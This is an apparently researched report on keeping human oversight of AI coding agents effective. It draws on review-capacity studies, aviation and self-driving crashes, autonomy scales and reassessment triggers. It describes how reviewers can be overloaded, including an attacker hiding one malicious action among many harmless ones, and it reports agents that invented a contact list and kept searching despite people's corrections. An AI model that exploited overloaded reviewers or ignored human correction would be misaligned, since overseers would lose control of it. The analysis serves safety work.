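*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the limit on proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. Suppose a developer has 20 hours a week for review, each agent finishes five runs a week, and a proper review takes an hour. The developer can supervise four agents. With ten agents, proper reviews would take 50 hours a week, so the developer has to skip 60% of the runs or spend an average of 24 minutes on each.

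*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what one software company did when it reached this limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it is added to the shared code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new requests.

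| Measure | Early 2025 (before the goal) | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It seems that people's capacity for careful review barely changed and that silent approvals and automated review covered the additional requests. Combining the shares with the volume shows that the number of requests without a human comment roughly quadrupled.

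Even so, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written requests were no more likely to be followed by fixes than by new features. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or the people who approved silently had never caught much. But reversals reflect only mistakes that somebody noticed and could undo, so they are weak evidence about irreversible loss. He and colleagues also caution that their measures miss incidents and long-term problems, and that they studied a single company with unusually good conditions for adopting AI.

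### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Sending more actions to a person can make their review worse, as in Turan's simulation of a reviewer who gets tired. The simulation uses 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting files. Software gives each action a risk score, and those above a threshold go to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold means fewer dangerous actions skip review, but each extra request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The safest threshold depends on how many reviews the person can do before getting tired.

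| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the safest policies let many dangerous actions through, partly because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions that the software scored poorly. More importantly, sending the reviewer everything was worse than sending about two-thirds, whatever the reviewer's capacity.

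This result comes from a model, not from observing people. Turan assumed that reviewers get worse with every request after a certain point, and the advantage of sending fewer requests follows from that assumption. His simulated reviewers also start out perfect, unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The simulated reviewers' reliability depends only on how many requests they have had, so rest doesn't restore it. The simulation is good reason for a company to measure how its reviewers perform late in a long queue, but it can't establish what share of actions to send for review.

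It also shows that an attacker can exploit a reviewer's limited capacity. In the model, an attacker hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions for review, the reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If the software sends 26%, the reviewer catches the malicious action. A busy group of agents could exhaust a reviewer in the same way without anyone intending it.

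### Several agents at once

Ten agents that each take 500 actions carry the same 39% risk as one agent that takes 5,000, if their errors are independent. They finish in a tenth of the time, which leaves a supervisor less time to notice a problem and intervene. Their errors may also be related. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of more than 350 AI models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between agents is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their errors were independent.

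Reid and colleagues also describe a public experiment in which an agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

They use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can properly check. They warn that an organisation can reach it long before any visible failure, because reviewers keep approving. Their report is an analytical framework that draws on research about overseers, and it doesn't measure how many agents a person can handle. Some developers already plan for far more agents than a person could follow. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*,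 quote Boris Cherny's description of a stage of AI adoption at which "hundreds to thousands of agents run" and people step in only for exceptions. Cherny said Anthropic was one stage earlier and moving towards it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, work on it would stop until they can. This could reveal that nobody understands what the agents have built, but it would not stop an agent from running a harmful command overnight.

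Reid and colleagues mainly recommend limiting each reviewer's workload, with the limit set in advance for each level of risk. The organisation would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many planted errors they find. When the load exceeds the limit, it would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also recommend that shutting down an agent shut down any others it has started, since those may otherwise keep running with nobody in charge.

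## Aircraft and test cars whose human role was reduced

Aviation and road testing faced these questions before the makers of AI agents did, and official investigators later examined the answers. Boeing gave a flight-control program on the 737 MAX more power without revisiting its assumptions about pilots, and Uber cut the crew of its automated test cars from two people to one. Both changes preceded fatal crashes. By contrast, before anyone flew with a smaller airline crew, European regulators asked whether it would be as safe.

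### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. To keep the handling consistent, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS could also activate by mistake. Boeing's safety argument was that the crew would notice and correct it. After the two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a team from nine countries and the European Union, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the system. According to the team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to recognise the fault and three to react.

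The three-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one. The review team found no studies that supported the guidance and traced the figure to an era when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events they expected. A manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

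In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. Fortune (2020) reports that one employee emailed another, "The reaction time was long." The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing never told the FAA about the test.

Boeing first designed the MCAS software for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the company extended it to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably near a stall without it. The maximum stabiliser movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

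MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, it reaches a limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, so the stabiliser moves no more than 0.6 degrees even if the pilot takes ten seconds to react. It takes about nine seconds to reach a limit of 2.5 degrees, so the stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees if the pilot reacts in four seconds and the full 2.5 if the pilot takes ten. With the higher limit, the effect of a single activation depended much more on how quickly the pilots reacted.

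MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time.

Boeing did not redo the argument. Its system safety assessment covered Revision C of the software's requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case. The same stabiliser movement does have more effect at high speed, but that decision left out what else the crew would be dealing with when a sensor failed.

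A second analysis also went out of date. Boeing had studied the worst combination of failures in the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and had rated it catastrophic. Because the rating could not get any worse, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing therefore missed what MCAS would do after a lesser failure of one sensor. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

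Boeing and the FAA followed the existing certification rules, but those rules did not catch this either. A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft has to show that the changed parts, and the parts affected by the change, meet the rules. The sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, so this requirement did not cover them, even though they affected MCAS. The review team recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change". It added that the FAA's guidance on which changes are substantial enough to require a new certificate focuses on large structural alterations and does not count software changes or changes in the crew's role.

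The crashes of a Lion Air 737 MAX on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on March 10, 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA office began to review MCAS. Its draft implied that the assumptions about pilot reaction time were faulty, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, but the second aircraft crashed before the office finished. The first two safety issues the FAA (2021) addressed in its review of the redesigned aircraft were the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands.

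The crashes had several causes, and a fresh assessment might not have prevented them. If Boeing had recalculated with the higher limit but still assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, it would have got a little over 1 degree of stabilizer movement, which it considered manageable. Someone also had to question the four-second assumption. When a company reassesses a safety argument after a change, it has to test the assumptions about people again as well as update the numbers in the calculation.

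### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested cars that drove themselves along mapped routes on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, with trained employees inside. The employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

Uber relied heavily on the operator to stay attentive, see hazards and react in time without a warning. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. When the software detected an emergency, it therefore delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. If the hardest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an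 alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking built in by Volvo, the car's maker, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

Uber's test cars at first had a second employee in the passenger seat, who used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both tasks to the driver. A new tablet had made recording simpler, and Uber could run more cars with one person in each.

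Uber called removing the second employee an operational decision. It had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan at the time, and the NTSB lists inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor in the crash. The tablet took over the second employee's official job of recording, but it could not replace another person watching the road or the effect on a driver of having a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB considers both to be layers of safety that Uber removed.

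On the evening of March 18, 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The test car's software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded the record of her previous positions.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
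|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the object will stay in the next lane | Still looking down; an attentive driver could have seen the woman |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
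| 0.02 | Gives up control | Steers left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

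The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which psychologists had measured in simulators decades earlier. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. One could argue that the case is about misconduct rather than staffing, because the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and she broke Uber's ban on phone use. But an employer that relies on somebody to watch a machine repeat a familiar route should expect attention to lapse and plan for it.

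Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used video from cameras inside its test cars to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Supervisors rarely checked the video unless somebody had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. The company's crash record would not have revealed these violations. In the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that involved cars driving themselves, another vehicle struck the test car in 33, and the test car hit something in only two.

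Arizona's rules also relied on the operator. From March 1, 2018, companies that tested cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that the cars met certain conditions. Companies that kept a person in the car were exempt, so Uber sent no statement. The state gave this exemption without asking how well the person could do the job.

Uber stopped testing after the crash and reworked its safety argument. When it restarted in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also reactivated Volvo's emergency braking and stopped suppressing its own system's emergency braking. It limited tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

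The automatic measures may have mattered more than the second person. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the others. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors. But when the British testing centre Thatcham Research recreated the crash with a dummy, the braking either prevented the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed. No comparable test has measured what difference a second employee with a laptop would have made.

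### Fewer pilots on European airliners

Large airliners fly with two pilots at the controls, and on long flights extra pilots let the crew take turns resting. Manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rested, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. A more distant idea was a single pilot for the whole flight.

The safety argument for having two pilots relies partly on each noticing the other's mistakes and being able to take over if the other falls ill. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether the proposed arrangement could be as safe as the existing one, so the researchers had to work out what the second pilot contributes and whether something else could provide it.

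The 2025 study concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show an equivalent level of safety, so two pilots stayed at the controls. The unresolved problems included a lone pilot becoming incapacitated or drowsy, the loss of cross-checking, the grogginess of a resting pilot woken for an emergency, and toilet breaks.

The researchers found that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot in cruise was as safe as flying with two, and under EASA's approach that was enough to keep the second pilot. They did not show that it was more dangerous, so airlines may be paying for pilots they do not need. Uber, by contrast, removed the second person from its test cars without having to show that one was as safe as two.

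### What carries over to AI agents

Investigators write reports about accidents, so the two crashes can't show how often companies reduce a human role without reassessment and have no accident. They are more useful for showing how a careful organisation can miss the change.

The hypothetical company could make Boeing's mistake with its database. Once the agent has the live database's password, the old saved approval for running the project's tests becomes dangerous even though nobody has changed it. Like the sensor on the 737 MAX, the approval affects the change without being affected by it, so a review of only what the company changed would miss it.

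The people in a safety argument also do things that nobody has written down. A developer who approves commands one by one gradually learns what the agent is working on, even if the approvals are careless. Auto mode replaces the approvals but not this knowledge. Before removing developers from a step, the company could follow the EASA study's method and list everything they contribute, including what is not in their job description.

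Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds shows the risk of relying on a figure without checking where it came from. A catch rate measured on volunteers who know they are judging requests has the same weakness as a reaction time measured on test pilots, because both groups are watching for a problem.

EASA's standard of "as safe as before" resembles the test Anthropic set for auto mode, but the baselines differ. Two-pilot airline crews have a long and good record as a safety check, so matching them is far stronger evidence of safety than matching users who click through prompts, which shows very little.

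Other parts of the comparison are weaker. MCAS did one thing, at a known rate and up to a known limit, so an engineer could calculate the effect of a slow response. A coding agent can run almost any command, and no equivalent calculation covers them all. Airline pilots need a licence and training for each type of aircraft they fly, while a developer needs neither to supervise an agent. Boeing got the human-review premise wrong for MCAS, and these differences make it harder to support for agents.

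The largest difference is who must agree to a change. Boeing needed the FAA's approval, and EASA could keep the second pilot because airlines need permission to fly without one. An agent's user can turn off approval prompts in a menu, and its maker can change the default, without asking anyone's permission.

A regulator's approval doesn't guarantee safety, and its power to refuse a change is of little use unless it gets a clear description of the change. The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX certification to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, which an FAA office of 45 oversaw. That office first kept the MCAS safety documents to review itself, but later delegated them too. The information the FAA did receive about MCAS was spread over several documents and went to separate groups. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that FAA involvement would probably have led to a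 safer design.

A company could not run an EASA-style study for every setting. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012 and got approval almost five years later, whereas a developer can change an agent's permissions several times in an afternoon. Most of those changes could waste a few hours' work at worst, so an aviation-style assessment would be out of proportion. Write access to customer records is a better candidate, because a mistake there may be permanent.

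Unlike aircraft and cars, agents can usually wait for a human decision. An approval prompt has no deadline, so a developer can take ten minutes to understand a command. The safety argument depends on human reaction time only if the company replaces approval with live monitoring. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, about as long as MCAS needed to move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, and nobody stopped it. Pilots could not make MCAS wait for their approval, but the company can require its agent to get approval before running any command that could destroy data.

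## Scales of autonomy and which changes they register

People usually describe a machine's autonomy with numbered levels. Engineers have used them since the 1970s, and researchers have recently written several scales for AI agents. Such a scale could help the hypothetical company if the number rose whenever its coding agent gained autonomy. The company could then record in its safety case the level the case was written for, and a higher number would show that the case was out of date.

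### Scales for operators and drivers

The oldest of these scales comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on people who steer underwater vehicles remotely. It has ten levels, which in the best-known wording run roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
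3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

An agent that asks before a command is at level 5 for that command. If it stops asking but still shows what it has done, it is at level 7.

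A task usually involves more than one decision, though. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and rate each stage separately. A coding agent that investigates a slow database query may do all the gathering and analysis alone but need approval to run the command it chooses. The researchers would set the level for each stage mainly by its effect on the person, such as workload and complacency, and then by the automation's reliability and how serious its mistakes would be.

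The driving levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, combine several questions in one number.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver and car share the task | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
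| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, when the car asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car | All conditions a driver could manage |

A car's level doesn't show how limited its operating conditions are. A car that drives itself along one quiet road and a car that covers a whole city can both be at Level 4. The level also doesn't depend on how many people supervise the car, so Uber's removal of the second employee from its test cars would not have changed their level. Under the standard, a level describes what the maker designed the car to do, and the standard includes no test to confirm it.

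### Scales for AI agents

Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as a design decision, name their five levels after the user's role:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and leads the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can comment or request changes but may have no way to take over.
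- Level 4, approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- Level 5, observer: the agent never asks. The user can read its log and press an emergency off-switch.

"Approver" is a confusing name for Level 4 for the company's purposes, because it suggests a developer who approves every command, while a Level 4 agent seldom asks. Feng and colleagues consider an agent that must consult its user before each action to have low autonomy. Claude Code's auto mode, which goes back to the developer after repeated blocks, is closer to their Level 4.

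The user can also be another AI agent. If a lead agent answers questions from nineteen others, all nineteen could be at Level 3 without any person seeing their questions. This matters to organisations that set their controls by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

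Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adapts the SAE levels into a scale from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy). It also rates efficacy (how much an agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity (how involved its goals are), and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets E.1 for efficacy because it can affect only the game, while Claude gets E.3.

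The efficacy rating combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in. The environment can be simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the world only through people. A live customer database doesn't fit any of these well, because it is neither simulated nor physical and the agent changes it directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the rating as a rough guide and suggest that reversibility could be added.

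*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks. Its performance levels rate what a system could do rather than how people use it, so a change of settings can't affect them. The paper also has a separate autonomy scale, on which the AI goes from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sets this scale beside the two above.

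The same label can therefore mean different things on different scales. The "consultant" is the AI at the second level of Morris and colleagues' scale, but the user at the third level of Feng and colleagues'. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has another scale for artificial agents, on which Level 4 is continuous full autonomy that a person can override. Feng and colleagues' Level 4 agent still asks for approval, so a safety case that says only "Level 4" is ambiguous.

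Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, rate an agent by reading the software that connects the model to its tools, without running it. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher:

- the actions the agent can take;
- the environment it runs in;
- how the software organises the work of its agents;
- whether it consults a person;
- how well a person can see what it is doing.

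Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and put seven at the level where agents never consult the user. Their agreement was 0.64 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.65 for whether the agent consults a person, but only 0.30 for the actions it can take, partly because developers add their own tools. Reading the code can also give a false impression of how much the agent consults people. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent ask for input after every step, but the agent can continue by itself after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply.

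Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use separate scales for an agent's capability and its permission. The capability level, from C1 to C5, sets an upper limit on the permitted level, from A1 to A5. At A1 a person does the work and calls on the agent for small tasks, and at A2 the agent only gives advice. At A3 the agent acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits without approving individual steps, and at A5 they set only the policies.

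Each action at A3 must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage. A coding agent could therefore commit code without asking, but would need approval or a way to limit the damage before erasing the repository's history.

### Testing the scales on the coding agent

The first two changes in the table below start from the company's original arrangement, in which the agent can reach only source code and a developer approves its commands. Few people would answer approval prompts for ten hours, so the other two changes start with those prompts already turned off. The answers follow from each scale's definitions, and raters could reasonably disagree about the ones marked "perhaps".

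| Scale | Approval removed | Live database added | Run of ten minutes becomes ten hours | One agent becomes twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Yes, 5 to 7 | No | No | No |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Yes, in choosing the action | No | No | No |
| SAE levels, by analogy | Only if the developer may also stop watching | No | Only if nobody is there to take over | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, to 4 or 5 | No | No | No |
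| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Yes, A.2 to A.3 or A.4 | Perhaps, in efficacy | Perhaps, in goal complexity | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Perhaps, "expert" to "agent" | No | No | No |
| Cihon and colleagues | Only if the change is in the code | Perhaps, in environment | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes, A3 to A4, if some commands are irreversible and have no other safeguard | No | A3 to A4, if somebody supervised the shorter run | Perhaps, capability C3 to C4 |

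The scales are best at registering a removed approval, because most of them describe who decides. But companies often remove approvals gradually, which can leave an agent at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale for some commands and level 7 for others. The scale has no rule for combining these into one number. If the company reports the highest level, the read-only commands already put the agent at 7, so removing every other approval would not change the reported level. If it reports the most common level, that level changes only when more than half of the commands skip review. But with a 90% catch rate, the company would exceed its limit of 2 harmful actions a month once more than about 11% of commands skipped review.

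Cihon and colleagues' method, which inspects an agent's source code, misses a different kind of change. When a developer answers "don't ask again" to a permission prompt, this changes a settings file on one computer but not the agent's source code.

In the company's example, access to the live database multiplied the expected loss by twenty. Most of the scales don't register this access because the developer still approves each command. Feng and colleagues deliberately left it out because they govern what an agent's tools can reach separately from its autonomy, though the autonomy certificates they propose would need renewing when those tools change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy rating is designed to rise with this kind of access, but how much it rises depends on how a rater classifies a database.

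Under Zheng and colleagues' process, an organisation asks whether the risk at a given level is acceptable before permitting it, and considers the level below if it isn't. Once the agent can reach the database, the company might choose A2 for database work, where the agent writes the command and a developer runs it. An alert triggered only by a rise in level would not help here, because the change calls for less autonomy. The process works only if somebody reassesses the risk after granting the access.

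Longer runs and larger numbers of agents mostly increase N, the number of actions in the formula for expected harm. In the earlier example, the chance of an uncaught harmful action rose from 0.5% in a run of 50 actions to 39% in a run of 5,000. Feng and colleagues mention "extended" and "long" time horizons at their upper levels, but set no duration at which the level changes. Cihon and colleagues distinguish agents whose exchanges must end from those whose exchanges can go on indefinitely, so raising a limit from ten exchanges to a thousand doesn't change the rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest plan length as a measure of goal complexity, but an agent can spend ten hours repeating a simple task.

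Zheng and colleagues do account for agents that work together. One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its four specialised agents are each at C3, but together with the supervising agent that divides up the work, they form a C4 system. Zheng and colleagues say the rating should apply to the whole system. Twenty agents working on twenty unrelated tasks don't form a system of this kind, even though a developer has just as much to review.

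In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues base their scale on how little users and developers specify, and list the number of agents and the places where an agent can act as separate characteristics. This division is sensible as long as people who quote an agent's level also quote the other characteristics.

### What critics say, and the replies

The test supports the complaint that a single autonomy rating hides several dimensions. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the SAE levels "misleading, 1-dimensional thinking" and proposes rating human control and automation separately, so that a system can be high on both. For example, the company's agent could write and test all its own code while the harness blocks any database command that a person hasn't approved. Most single scales would place this agent in the middle, which describes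 neither its coding nor its database access well.

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, rejects degrees of autonomy. It argues that regulators who think in levels end up trying to govern the model's supposed agency, when they should audit the developer's decisions, such as which functions the agent may call, which outside services it can reach and how its sandbox limits it. Such an audit would find the database password straight away, but it would find nothing wrong with a developer who approves every prompt without reading it.

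Most of the levels track the formula's c, the share of harmful actions that a person reviews, but none includes d, the share of reviewed harmful actions that the person catches. Two companies could both be at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale even if reviewers at one caught 90% of the harmful actions they reviewed and reviewers at the other caught 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured in its testers.

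A second complaint is that the labels describe intended design, not actual use. Feng and colleagues define levels by what the developer designed, but Anthropic's data showed that experienced users approve far more automatically than new users do. Feng and colleagues themselves ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at Level 4, and point out that an agent one easy approval away from a harmful result is about as risky as an agent that needs no approval, though the two are at different levels.

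One proposed way to test a developer's claim about its agent's level is to have the agent first attempt a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise the tester adds help in stages, first answering approval requests, then giving advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. This could expose an agent that is supposed to ask for approval but continues when nobody answers. However, the threshold measures task completion rather than harm, and the agent may behave differently when the company's developers use it.

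Critics also worry that people read a higher level as an achievement. The US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that levels of autonomy had been "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. Morris and colleagues' scale is more open to this reading than most, since its levels are meant to mark progress towards general intelligence. But they treat autonomy as a choice that greater capability makes possible, and recommend choosing the form of interaction carefully for each use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the system's effects are contained, its capabilities limited and its aims reliably aligned with people's.

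Zheng and colleagues give the most practical answer, which is to record the decision to keep a system at a low permitted level. ExxonMobil runs its C4 data-repair system at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. It runs its C3 system for oil-field engineers at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. The company can also lower a permitted level again without reassessing the system's capability. Both examples come from the organisation that wrote the framework, so they show that a large company can set permitted levels separately from capability, but not that doing so prevents losses.

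In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies that his critics expected too much of the 1978 scale. It was meant to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and was never intended to guide design. That is a fair defence of the original scale, but less so of later scales meant to guide decisions about risk.

Other researchers hoped that levels would predict how well people perform. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) studied intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning report that models from human factors research were of little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies on complex process control. If they are right, the company can't infer its developers' catch rate from its agent's level.

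The best argument for short scales is that people will use them. Zheng and colleagues note that lawyers and risk managers often assess autonomy alongside engineers, and that organisations apply complicated frameworks inconsistently or ignore them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that without gradations, regulators would hold very different agents to the same standard. A level on a short scale is good enough for deciding which of a company's fifty agents to examine first, but too coarse to show that one agent has changed since its last examination.

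### Control, oversight and their conditions

Manheim and Homewood argue that levels of autonomy miss so much because most of them assume a single loop, with the person either inside or outside it. In this loop, someone observes a situation, orients themselves, decides and acts. The military strategist John Boyd, who devised this model, put nearly all of its complexity into the "orient" step, making sense of what one sees. Levels concentrate on who decides and who acts, but the failures that critics describe, such as losing track of the situation or trusting the machine too much, are mostly failures to orient. For example, a developer who approves a database command without knowing what else depends on that table has made the decision without understanding what the command would do.

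Manheim and Homewood would describe the supervision itself. They distinguish control, which prevents failures, from oversight, which mostly detects and repairs them, but which one applies depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. In their example of an automated production line with an inspector who rejects faulty products, the inspector provides oversight from outside if the system is the line alone, and is a human in the loop if the system includes the inspector. The company's overnight runs have the same ambiguity. If no code reaches customers until a developer has reviewed it in the morning, the review is control over what the company releases, but only oversight of the commands that ran at night. A single level such as "approver" or "observer" can describe only one of these, and the claim of no irreversible loss depends on the night's commands.

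A change in how a machine is used can make supervision ineffective even if the machine stays the same. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain or after a sensor fails. If the owner uses the car to transport children on their own, nobody in it can take over. Similarly, a car that pulls over and waits for instructions relies on somebody noticing, which may not happen if it is making deliveries with nobody inside. Neither change in use would alter the car's software or the autonomy level its maker gave it.

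For each method of supervision, they recommend writing down when it acts, which risks it addresses, what the person does, what conditions it needs, how it can fail, and when somebody will review it. For the company's approval prompts, the conditions might be that the agent can reach only source code, that a developer is present, and that each developer gets no more than a hundred prompts a day. Live database access breaks the first condition, a ten-hour overnight run breaks the second, and twenty agents that all ask one developer would probably break the third. If the company removes the prompts, the form describes a safeguard that no longer exists. The form would therefore register all four changes, but it helps only if somebody checks the conditions against the agent's current settings. It is also harder to use across many agents, because fifty forms can't be compared at a glance the way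 fifty levels can.

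## Designing a trigger for fresh assessment

A reassessment trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires someone to re-examine all or part of a safety case. Manheim and Homewood recommend writing down the conditions a safeguard needs, but the company also has to notice when one fails and know what to do about it. Some laws and company policies already include triggers, and researchers have proposed others for AI systems.

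### From a baseline to a decision

The company begins with a baseline, the conditions under which it collected its evidence. When it wrote the safety case for its coding agent, a developer approved every command that changed something, the agent could reach only source code, and the agent never worked unattended. The company turns each condition into a number or a list that somebody can check later, then sets thresholds. The thresholds below are illustrative.

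| Quantity | Baseline | Retest the affected part | Redo the case or suspend the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions a developer reviews | 100% | Below 95% | Below 89% |
| Share of harmful actions developers catch | 90% | Below 85% | Below 80% |
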